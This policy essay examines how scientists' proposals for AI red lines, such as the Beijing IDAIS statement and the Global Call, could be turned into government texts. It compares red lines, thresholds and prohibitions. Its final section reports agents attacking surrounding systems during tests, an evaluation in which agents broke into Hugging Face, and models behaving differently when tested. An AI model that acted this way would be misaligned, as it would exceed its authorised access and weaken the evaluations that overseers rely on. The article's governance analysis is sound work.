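# Drafting AI red lines so that governments can adopt them

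## How a scientists' statement becomes a government text

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that its proponents believe nobody may cross under any circumstances. Scientists, former heads of government and campaign groups have proposed such limits for AI systems that copy themselves, help make weapons or attack computer networks, and they want governments to write them into declarations, treaties and laws. A scientists' statement has to persuade readers that a danger is real, whereas a government text has to specify what a state or company may not do, in words that other governments will accept and officials can apply to particular cases. Two prominent proposals, a statement that scientists signed in Beijing in 2024 and a campaign that began at the United Nations in 2025, leave most of that drafting undone.

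### The Beijing statement

In March 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for two days and signed a list of five limits. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began near Oxford in October 2023 and that an organisation called the Safe AI Forum runs. The lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are short:

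- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should have the ability to make copies of itself, or to improve itself, without "explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well as exact copying.
- Power seeking: no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
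- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks on computer networks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signatories said the list was incomplete and promised to add to it. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI policy in China, counted 24 signatories in its newsletter AI Safety in China. Three of them, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Others came from government or industry, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, some UK government officials, and two men from Chinese AI companies, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance. Concordia AI added that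 the statement contains no binding requirements, so the two men had not committed their companies to anything concrete.

The requests to governments take up more of the document than the five red lines do. Under its proposals, governments would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that regulators know which systems in their country are the most advanced and can stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt requirements that match across the world. To keep its access to global markets, a country would have to pass an international audit against the global standard, and new multilateral institutions would enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show, through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line.

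The signatories also urged researchers to develop methods to "operationalize" the lines before there was any serious risk of crossing them. They were in effect admitting that the wording in March 2024 was not yet precise enough for an official or an evaluator to decide whether a given case is a breach.

On the second day, the scientists took their text to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Six months later, Ya-Qin Zhang, a signatory and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, told the organisers that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as references for their policies and regulations (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). He did not name any law or clause. A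 government can welcome a statement, and even consult it, but still publish a text that contains none of the five red lines. Both reports come from people with a stake in the dialogues' success.

At the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The word "verifiable" improved on the Beijing statement, at least in describing what a usable red line needs. At the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the signatories asked states to commit to coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

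### The Global Call

Two months after the Shanghai meeting, campaigners took the phrase to the United Nations. On 22 September 2025, as the 80th session of the General Assembly got under way, two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 200 eminent individuals and 50 organisations supported it at the launch, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The campaign now lists over 300 individuals, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, and over 90 organisations.

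The text makes a single request, that governments conclude an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers offer ten examples of red lines. Six limit what people do with AI, such as handing over nuclear launch decisions or running social scoring, and four come under the heading of AI behaviours, such as replicating without authorisation. But the organisers state that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and they leave definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

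A Nobel laureate in economics, a children's-rights campaigner and the chief scientist of OpenAI have all signed the same statement without having to agree on what counts as a self-replicating system. Their signatures therefore show support for having limits, but not for any particular wording. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up at each of the six workshops they held in the half-year after the launch: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Participants agreed on these subjects without having to accept specific wording for any of them.

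The request also differs from the plan for achieving it. Under the organisers' published timetable, states could have endorsed initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, and the outcome document of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July could have set out clear and verifiable ones. By the end of the year, governments would have either started a General Assembly resolution noting and welcoming the lines and inviting negotiations, or issued a joint ministerial statement launching treaty talks. Even if every step had gone to plan, 2026 would have ended with the opening of negotiations, not with enforceable limits.

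The UN's leadership is working to a later date. On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. In the sentence quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he called the framework "principles-based" and mentioned no prohibition.

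### Five kinds of government text

Uptake is the appearance of a proposed limit in a government text. It comes in degrees, and the texts can be ranked by how much they commit a government to.

| Rung | Kind of text | Who settles the words | What a government takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chair's summary | The person or state that chairs the meeting | Nothing; the summary records what came up |
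| 2 | Political declaration | The governments that launch it, sometimes after talks with others | Political support, with no legal duty |
| 3 | General Assembly resolution | A sponsoring state or a facilitator, in talks with other UN members | A recommendation to itself and others |
| 4 | Treaty | The negotiating states | A legal duty, if it joins |
| 5 | Domestic law | A government and its legislature | Enforcement against persons and companies |

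A chair's summary is easy to obtain because the other participants do not sign it. It is still useful to campaigners because it puts a phrase on record that later drafters can reuse.

A political declaration needs governments to endorse it. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a statement on controlling the most advanced AI models, and 22 leaders endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment and ask UN members to explore a new institution that would, among other tasks, bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The declaration doesn't create the institution or define any thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Governments that disagree about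 where a limit should lie can all support a text that leaves the threshold to be set later.

General Assembly resolutions carry the authority of the whole UN membership but are seldom legally binding. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), published by the UN's training institute, UNITAR, explains that they are recommendations, except for decisions on matters such as the UN's budget and internal administration. It reprints a 1986 legal opinion from the UN Secretariat that an ordinary resolution does not legally bind even the states that vote for it. Such a resolution does give the Secretariat a mandate to act. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI governance on 21 March 2024, ten days after the Beijing statement. The United States introduced it, and more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. In AI Safety in China, Concordia AI read the resolution's provisions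 on testing, evaluation and the reporting of misuse as the minimum on which all countries then agreed.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The UN General Assembly can adopt the final text of a treaty by resolution, as UNITAR notes, but that vote does not make any state a party. A treaty also does not usually bind companies directly. It needs national implementation, meaning the laws and penalties a state uses to apply the treaty to people and companies under its jurisdiction. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* accept this, and in their scheme governments would turn the agreement into domestic law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations.

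The ladder ranks levels of commitment, not the order in which steps happen, and a high rung may cover fewer countries than a low one. The European Union banned certain uses of AI in its AI Act without waiting for a world treaty, but the ban applies only within the Union's jurisdiction. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which calls for a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance, has the backing of all 193 member states by the Global Call's count, but it is not legally binding.

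### How negotiators settle the words

A General Assembly resolution is one long sentence, and the force of a phrase depends partly on where it appears. The preamble gives the reasons for acting, in paragraphs that each open with a participle, such as "Recalling" or "Noting with concern". The numbered operative paragraphs follow, each opening with a present-tense verb, and state what the Assembly has decided or wants done. According to the UN's *Drafting Resolutions*, a guide for students who simulate UN meetings, some imprecision is tolerable in the preamble, while clear and precise operative wording has more political impact and is easier to carry out. The choice of verb also affects how strong the wording is. "Requests" is neutral, "Calls upon" is stronger, "Urges" is stronger still, and "Demands" is rare.

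A draft could therefore note with concern in its preamble that AI systems may one day copy themselves, and encourage research in its operative part. This would not count as uptake, because the text would contain no limit, though campaigners might celebrate the mention. If an operative paragraph called upon states to prohibit AI systems that can copy themselves, the limit would have reached the third rung.

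A state, known as the sponsor, puts forward the first draft. It may consult other delegations before submitting the draft, or submit it and let a facilitator run informal talks afterwards. In a long negotiation, delegates go through the text passage by passage, put square brackets around any words they cannot agree on, and move on. After the first reading, a hypothetical red line might read "States [should/shall] [restrict/prohibit] the deployment of" a particular kind of system. At the next reading, the delegates return only to the bracketed words. There is a strong convention against reopening passages they have provisionally agreed, since doing so can prolong the whole negotiation.

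The usual aim is consensus, which means that the Assembly adopts a text without a vote because no state objects. The Center for Family and Human Rights (C-Fam), a lobby group that campaigns at the UN against language on abortion and gender, reports in *The Importance of Consensus at the UN* that the Assembly adopts over 350 resolutions a year, roughly 80 per cent of them by consensus. When talks fail, the sponsor can call a vote, which is decided by a simple or two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count.

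No single government can veto a red line in the General Assembly, but one government can deny it consensus. In September 2026, President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A sponsor who faces that objection can soften the draft until the United States stops objecting, or can win a vote without the consensus that negotiators value.

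The sponsor would lose the standing of agreed language, which is wording that states have accepted in an earlier text and can reuse without reopening the argument. In the strict usage that C-Fam describes, only text that the General Assembly adopted by consensus qualifies, and a paragraph on which a state has entered a reservation does not. Delegates prefer agreed language because most resolutions come back every year or two, and it is quicker to carry a settled paragraph forward than to negotiate it again. A government that objects to words it accepted last year also has to explain what has changed. Habit and office procedure also favor reuse. When a draft builds on an earlier resolution, UN editors tell delegates to download the adopted text and work from it, and to flag any closely negotiated wording, including punctuation, so that nobody corrects it by mistake.

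Even wording that delegates readily accept in one resolution can cause a dispute when a sponsor moves it into a resolution on a different subject. Once a contested phrase is established in UN usage, its opponents find it nearly impossible to remove. Careful delegations therefore examine new wording closely, and they will have a lot to examine in a red line written entirely in new words.

Compromise also tends to make a text less clear. The UN guide acknowledges that informal consultations can leave the final language unclear, and UN editors recognise that "constructive ambiguity" is sometimes intentional. Delegations that disagree on the substance may choose a word because each can interpret it in its own way. Although this is a sensible way to finish a negotiation, it works poorly for a red line, because the ambiguity returns when somebody has to decide whether a particular AI system is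 in breach.

### The parts of a clause

To turn a scientists' red line into an operative paragraph or a treaty article, a drafter has to settle five things: what the limit is called, what it forbids (its object), how to test for a breach, where its vocabulary comes from, and whom it binds (the duty-bearer). The deception line from Beijing, for example, is persuasive but leaves several of these open.

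The scientists' statement calls its rule against misleading designers or regulators a "red line", a term with no fixed legal effect. A government that adopted the rule would still have to decide whether it was accepting a flat prohibition or a threshold that triggers some lesser duty. Under the rule, a system must not "be able to" mislead these people. Read literally, that wording covers a model that could mislead them but never has.

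The test depends on the word "consistently", but the statement specifies neither a number of trials nor a success rate. The test also depends on the other four lines. An evaluator cannot establish that a system has hidden its capacity to increase its power "unduly" until somebody has defined "unduly". The sentence uses ordinary English that is not based on any treaty, whereas the weapons line refers to two conventions that most governments have already joined.

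The sentence does not specify who must comply. Its grammatical subject is an AI system, which cannot sign a treaty or pay a fine. Elsewhere in the statement, the signatories put the burden of proof on developers and ask regulators to prevent crossings. The organisers' summary of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, refers to prohibiting the development of systems that can deceive their creators. Development is something a company does and a state can forbid. But the line the scientists signed leaves unclear whether a government is in breach when a company on its territory builds such a system, or only when the government builds one itself.

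## Red line, threshold or prohibition: what each name commits a government to

Campaigners, regulators and lawyers often use "red line", "threshold" and "prohibition" for the same limit, but each word creates a different expectation of what happens when somebody reaches it. If a government draws a red line, other states expect it to respond when somebody crosses it. Reaching a threshold triggers a duty, which may be no more than adding safeguards. A prohibition makes an act unlawful for a named party. The choice of word affects what ministers think they are agreeing to, but it does not settle a text's legal force, since a treaty can bind its parties without using the word "prohibit" and a political declaration is not binding even if it uses it.

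### Red line

Israeli politicians have spoken of red lines since at least 1975, when Foreign Minister Yigal Allon used the phrase about the Arab states, according to the linguist Ben Zimmer on the website Visual Thesaurus. The Hebrew equivalent also refers to the crucial water level of the Sea of Galilee. Another possible origin, to which The Spectator's *What exactly is a red line* gives little weight, is the mark for maximum speed on a safety gauge. In either case, the original image is of a measured level, which is closer to a threshold than to the threat that diplomats now mean by the phrase.

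In *Crossing the Red Line*, Robinson, Diehl and Pack classify red lines as coercive diplomacy. A state or group of states names an act and warns another state that it may be punished for committing it. A deterrent red line is meant to preserve the present situation and can stand indefinitely, while a compellent one demands a change, usually by a deadline. Turkey drew a compellent red line in 1998 when it demanded that Syria expel the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Neither kind needs a legal basis, and Robinson and colleagues point out that states draw many red lines against conduct that international law permits, such as the early stages of a nuclear programme.

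The scientists who met in Beijing wrote five red lines that keep the severity the phrase has in diplomacy but not the threat. The closest thing to a punishment is a requirement elsewhere in their statement that a country pass an audit to keep its access to global markets.

Syria is the standard example of the harm an unenforced red line can do. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons there would cross a red line for the United States. A year later the Syrian regime gassed Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Obama did not order a strike, and in September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, judge that, whether or not American policy was wise, the United States "bungled" its execution and unnecessarily damaged relations with France. The threat may still have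 had some effect, since Syria agreed to give up its weapons.

Obama's position was also legally weak. According to Robinson and colleagues, an American strike would have been illegal in almost any scenario, because international law allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. As pressure grew, he told reporters that he hadn't set the red line and that "the world" had, meaning the treaty against chemical weapons. He was in effect replacing his own threat with an existing prohibition.

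Governments have reason to be wary of the phrase "red line". INSS (2022), an Israeli security institute, traces many failures of deterrence to a conflict between leaders' wish to keep their threats vague, so that they have room to manoeuvre, and the need for a threat to be clear if it is to be credible. Foreign Policy's *Red Lines in the Sand* recounts that in 2012 the Obama administration refused to draw the unambiguous line on Iran's nuclear programme that Israel's prime minister was publicly demanding. Holper, an expert interviewed for *Political 'red lines'* (2024) by the German broadcaster DW, described the same dilemma, saying that a government that draws a red line doesn't want to impose heavy sanctions but has to if somebody crosses it. A foreign ministry that understands an AI red line in this sense will want to know what it would owe its allies if a company in a third country crossed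 the line.

Chinese officials use "red line" more broadly. Diplomats use it as a threat, most often over Taiwan, but in domestic policy a red line (*hongxian*) is commonly a planning limit. China's Environmental Protection Law, revised in 2014, requires the state to draw "ecological protection red lines" around sensitive areas, and officials defend a red line of 1.8 billion *mu* (120 million hectares) of farmland. "Bottom line" (*dixian*) usually means a minimum standard, and "bottom-line thinking" means preparing for the worst case. A Chinese official could therefore take "AI red line" to mean a limit that the state sets and its own agencies enforce, while an American official hears a commitment to punish whoever crosses it.

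### Threshold

Safety regulators set thresholds so that people can use dangerous technologies without unacceptable risk. Governments define such limits internationally for civil nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, according to *AI risk thresholds* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. AI companies have since taken up the method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes company frameworks in which a model that reaches a defined capability level triggers a required response, such as a pause in deployment or tighter security.

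On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the word "threshold" in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. They acknowledge their role in "identifying thresholds at which the risks" of designing, developing, deploying or using the most advanced AI systems "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". They also "plan" to identify these thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

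The ministers promised to look for the thresholds but did not promise to stop anyone from passing them. They recognised that severe risks could come from a system able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. That phrase does not cover help for a government's own weapons programme, though the same paragraph reaffirms the treaties that bind states.

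One passage in the ministers' statement resembles the Beijing statement of two months earlier, but it describes a risk instead of setting a limit. The scientists in Beijing wrote that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ministers list replication "without explicit human approval or permission" among the abilities that could pose severe risks, and they propose to work with developers on safeguards.

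The AI Seoul Summit wording measures risk "without appropriate mitigations", so a developer can pass the threshold and carry on if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Suppose a government tolerates at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. Evaluators put the chance at one in 1,000 when the model has no safeguards, which is ten times the limit. The developer then screens its users and filters their requests, and the evaluators judge that these measures would prevent 95 per cent of such attacks. The remaining chance is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or one in 20,000, which is below the limit, so the developer may release the model. Under a red line, a developer can use safeguards to keep a system from crossing the limit, but a system that crosses it is in breach whatever safeguards it has.

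Several accounts of the statement made it sound stronger than it was. Computer Weekly reported in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that the governments would set "red lines". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes the thresholds as ones that "must not be crossed without effective mitigation", but the ministers' statement contains no such duty. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, was more careful in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. She said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, whereas countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". China attended the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

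CFG wanted governments at the French summit in February 2025 to agree on interim thresholds without waiting for better science. It argued that AI capabilities are growing quickly and that an imperfect threshold protects the public better than none. The first thresholds would be qualitative, based on whether a model can help with biological synthesis, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code. CFG would combine these with a ceiling on the computing power used in training, with precedents at 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order of the time. Experts would set the interim thresholds by consensus, as they have in radiology and food safety where data were scarce. They would then revise the thresholds regularly and replace them with quantitative ones where possible.

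Officials can easily check a computing limit, but computing power is only a proxy for danger. Capability tests measure danger more directly but are harder to apply. CFG's proposal also leaves the consequences largely to national regulators. Under it, a model that reaches a threshold "may pose particularly significant risks", which is a warning but not yet an order. Experts who regularly revise a limit can also raise it as well as lower it. This helps regulators take account of new knowledge, but anyone who wants a permanent limit will see it as a way of making concessions.

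Some researchers have tried to make thresholds stricter by tying them to "intolerable" risk. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, take as their model the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as requiring prohibition rather than "managed mitigation". Most AI thresholds aren't yet precise enough for that. Companies use the phrase "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons. It identifies the right worry, but without a number, two regulators could apply it differently. The ministers' "meaningfully assist" has the same weakness.

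One remedy they discuss is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each link carries a probability. For a cyberattack, the network would connect a model's abilities with the attackers who might use it and the defences they would meet, and estimate the probability that harm would exceed a set level. If that probability were too high, it could trigger a pause or a compulsory audit. But there have been few relevant attacks, so many of the network's probabilities would come from expert judgement, and a precise-looking result could rest on a good deal of guesswork.

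A law can set a numerical threshold for catastrophe without prohibiting anyone from crossing it. Jackson and colleagues count California's Senate Bill 53 as part of a move towards enforceable "red lines". They say it sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The duties they list are to assess such risks and publish the assessments and safety measures, and a developer could fulfil these duties and still release the model.

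### Prohibition

To draft a prohibition, a lawyer needs to know who must obey it, what act it forbids and what penalty follows a breach. Product safety law has many examples, such as the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's 1988 ban on lawn darts after they had caused a few deaths (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024, *The AI Red Line Challenge*). That ban applied to a physical product that inspectors could recognise and sellers could take off the shelves. The EU's AI Act also prohibits certain uses of AI.

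Randolph and Rotenberg use "red line", "ban" and "prohibition" almost interchangeably, and the difference matters little for their purpose. They want AI safety institutes to be able to block the deployment of unsafe systems, and assessments to end in a decision on whether to go ahead. The difference does matter in an international text, such as the General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which they cite. The resolution calls on states to "cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. That wording would suit a prohibition, but the resolution provides no penalty.

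Binding prohibitions also have gaps. Robinson and colleagues read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as prohibiting only the production of nuclear weapons, which would let a state lawfully develop most of the technology and stop just short of a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise lets states hold most of the relevant chemicals for peaceful purposes, even though making those chemicals is most of the work of making the weapon. An AI prohibition that covered only the finished weapon would still allow most of the help a model could give in making one.

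Enforcement between states is also slow and uncertain. A state that wants to sue another at the International Court of Justice must show that it was harmed, and the court must have jurisdiction over both. UN sanctions normally need the approval of the Security Council, where any permanent member can block them. A prohibition is much easier to enforce at home, where a government can fine a company or prosecute its managers. But it also takes more money and effort, because the government has to draft the law, pay inspectors and face opposition from a domestic industry that would prefer a threshold.

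### Three words in one campaign

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses all three names. Its organisers define red lines as "specific prohibitions" on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". The signed text asks for AI providers to be "accountable to shared thresholds". The organisers also want a future treaty to contain "a clear list of prohibitions".

The three terms could describe a single arrangement. A treaty might prohibit the release of any system above a certain threshold, and campaigners might call that a red line. But the organisers also offer company safety frameworks as evidence that firms have begun to put red lines on AI behaviours into practice. Their main example is OpenAI's rule for models with critical cyber abilities, under which the company would halt further development only until it has specified adequate safeguards. They also cite the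 pledge that companies made at Seoul, which concerns risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

A government that accepted the call would not know whether a developer with good safeguards may go ahead. If the rule is "under any circumstances", the developer may not, and the company frameworks are poor models for it. If the rule is "shared thresholds", the developer may, and the campaign is asking for something much closer to the Seoul statement. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), from The Future Society, one of the two organisers, combines the terms as "red line thresholds", which doesn't settle the question. The ambiguity suits a broad list of signatories, but it would be the first thing negotiators dispute.

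### One biological weapons limit, written three ways

A hypothetical limit on help with biological weapons shows how much depends on the answer. A drafter could write:

- **As a red line:** "No AI system may, under any circumstances, help anyone to develop, produce, acquire or use a biological weapon."
- **As a threshold:** "Signatories will identify the level at which an AI system could meaningfully help a non-state actor to develop, produce, acquire or use a biological weapon, and will require appropriate mitigations for any system at or above that level."
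- **As a prohibition:** "Each State Party shall prohibit any person under its jurisdiction from supplying an AI system that fails the test in Annex A, and shall punish breaches with criminal penalties."

| | Red line | Threshold | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signatory must do first | Nothing specific beyond supporting the limit | Find the level and write rules for mitigation | Pass a criminal law |
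| What follows when a system reaches the limit | Pressure to respond, in a way the text leaves open | The developer must add safeguards | The supplier faces prosecution |
| Whether good safeguards allow release | Only if they prevent all such help | Yes, if they are appropriate | Only if the system passes the annex test with them switched on |
| How the signatory itself can fail | It tolerates a crossing and loses credibility | It never sets the level, or accepts weak safeguards | It passes no law, or does not enforce it |

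A hypothetical developer has a model that can guide an untrained person through difficult steps in growing a pathogen, and adds a filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. Read literally, the red line forbids the model because one request still gets through, but it doesn't specify who must withdraw the model. Under the threshold, officials would judge whether the filter is good enough, and they might well approve it. Under the prohibition, a prosecutor would look up the pass mark in the annex.

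A red line has the strongest language but requires the least of a government when it signs. A prohibition requires the most, and the government can't apply it until somebody has written the annex. A threshold falls in between, and its signatories can put off setting the level, as the leaders who endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration did.

### Does a strong name help?

Supporters of the term "red line" can point to the attention it attracts, including the Global Call's long list of prominent signatories. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* reports that participants in the public consultation before the French summit, and respondents to a separate civil-society poll, gave priority to "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI". But neither the signatures nor the poll compares the term with an alternative. The same people might have supported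 a call for AI prohibitions, and the words "clear and enforceable" may have appealed to them more than "red lines" did.

The opposing argument is that ministries avoid a phrase that commits them to a response. The Obama administration's refusal over Iran and the choice of "thresholds" at Seoul support this. The campaign's organisers similarly decided not to centre their text on "extinction", another strong word, because they expected it to stop most heads of state and organisations from signing. But the Iranian case involved a threat of war, which an AI agreement need not contain. And the ministers at Seoul may have chosen "thresholds" because companies were already using the word, or because they could not yet say what to forbid.

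Governments accept strong language when they know what it covers, as they did with UNESCO's call to prohibit social scoring and with the EU's binding bans. This suggests that unclear scope and open-ended duties deter ministries more than severe wording does, although nobody appears to have tested this by showing officials the same clause under different names. Campaigners can reasonably keep "red line" for the title and speeches. In the operative text, drafters would do better to write "shall prohibit" or "shall require mitigations above" a stated threshold, so that each government can see whether it is accepting a ban or a duty to mitigate.

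## What is forbidden: a use, a behaviour or a capability

A red line can limit what people do with AI (a use line), what an AI system does (a behaviour line) or what a system is able to do (a capability line). The choice among these determines what evidence would show a breach, when officials could have it, and which part of a government could act on it.

### Three objects

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 article on the OECD's site, sorts red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. A ban on mass surveillance in public spaces is a red line on use. Nobody may deploy an AI system for that purpose, even if the system is technically capable of it. The matching red line on behaviour applies to the system itself. For example, an AI agent must never track the movements of its user's neighbours, even if the user asks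 it to for security reasons.

Some of the article's behaviour lines are really capability lines. Its surveillance example requires systems to be "unable to conduct public surveillance", which concerns ability, whereas its biological weapons example requires them to "refuse all requests" for help, which concerns conduct. If a model could explain how to grow a pathogen but always refused, it would comply with a behaviour line and breach a capability line.

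The difference between a capability line and a behaviour line matters most when a dangerous ability is part of an ordinary one. Any model that writes fluent letters can write one in someone else's name, so a capability line against impersonation would forbid most language models. A behaviour line would require only that the system never claim to be human.

| | Use line | Behaviour line | Capability line |
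|---|---|---|---|
| Example | No authority may use AI for mass surveillance of public spaces | No AI agent may track a neighbour, even on request | No AI system may be able to carry out certain cyberattacks |
| Evidence of a breach | Somebody put a system to the forbidden use | The system did the forbidden thing, in a test or in service | A test shows that the system can do it |
| When it is available | Usually after deployment, often after harm | Partly in tests before release, partly in service | Before release, sometimes during development |
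| Who could act | Police, a data protection authority or a purchasing ministry | A product-safety or sector regulator | A licensing authority, advised by a testing institute |

Red lines that forbid particular uses of AI suit ordinary law enforcement. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* predicts that governments will enforce them mainly by penalising violations afterwards, as they do with other limits on human conduct. Officials can sometimes act before a violation occurs, for instance when a city publishes a tender for a forbidden surveillance system.

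For behaviour lines, the Forum expects both design requirements before release and penalties after it. A regulator could refuse to certify a system that misbehaves in tests, but a system that passes may still misbehave later, under instructions that nobody tested. The OECD article puts the burden of proof on developers but concedes that they probably cannot meet it for many current language models.

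A capability test can give officials evidence before anybody has misused the system. If a model performs the forbidden task, the test has shown that it has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right instructions or tools. Some models also perform differently when they detect a test.

### The Beijing cyberattack line

The five red lines in the IDAIS Beijing statement differ in what they restrict. Three restrict capabilities. One says no AI system should "be able to" launch, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm, and the lines on replication and deception also use "able to". The power-seeking line restricts behaviour, because it forbids systems to "take actions". The weapons line mostly concerns a system's effect on other people's abilities.

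Deleting "be able to" would turn the cyberattack line into a behaviour line, under which no AI system should autonomously execute such attacks. Two events in 2026 show how much this change matters.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It released the model two days later. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

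The ability to carry out attacks from a general goal is very close to what the Beijing line forbids. However, OpenAI's description of Astra focuses on finding and exploiting flaws, and its published tests measured whether the model could break into software, not how much money a victim would lose. An official applying the "able to" wording would have to infer the losses. The official could reasonably do so, and conclude that Astra crosses the line, because a model that can break into many well-protected systems with little guidance could very probably do serious financial damage.

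The official could also have acted before the release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical abilities. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, and a developer that can't rule out an ability has not done so. If the Beijing wording had been law, a regulator would have had 27 days to stop the release.

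On OpenAI's own evidence, Astra was not in breach of the "does" wording when the company released it. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding computer systems instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a threshold, so a model at the Critical level may go ahead if its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were adequate, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

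Because of those safeguards, it matters whether "AI system" means the underlying model or the product that customers receive, and the Beijing wording leaves this open. OpenAI's published results on breaking into software come from a version with special access for defensive work. In tests that tried to talk Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests, and further filters back up those refusals. A company could argue that the product cannot carry out the attacks even though the model can. To prevent that argument, a drafter has to specify whether evaluators will test the model or the product.

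In the other event, an actual intrusion in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. It is unclear whether the "does" wording covers this case, because the Beijing line applies only to attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and OpenAI's account gives no figure for losses. The "able to" wording has the same difficulty. The intrusion proves that the agents could break in, but an official would still have to estimate how much damage they could have done.

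The World Economic Forum's list includes a simpler behaviour line, "No breaking into computer systems", which covers any unauthorised access. The July intrusion breaches it whatever the losses were. A use line would fit the case poorly, because OpenAI was using its agents to run an evaluation, not to attack another company. The Forum recommends behaviour lines for unintended harm of this kind.

The intrusion also casts doubt on whether testing before release is a safe way to collect evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A behaviour line that applied only to released products would not cover any of these cases.

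The main argument for the "able to" wording is that it lets officials intervene before an attack. The main argument against it is that defenders need the same ability to find and repair flaws, and OpenAI plans to expand access to Astra for that purpose. Read strictly, the Beijing line would forbid even a model that only defenders could use. The "does" wording would permit that model, but officials could not intervene until it had done something forbidden.

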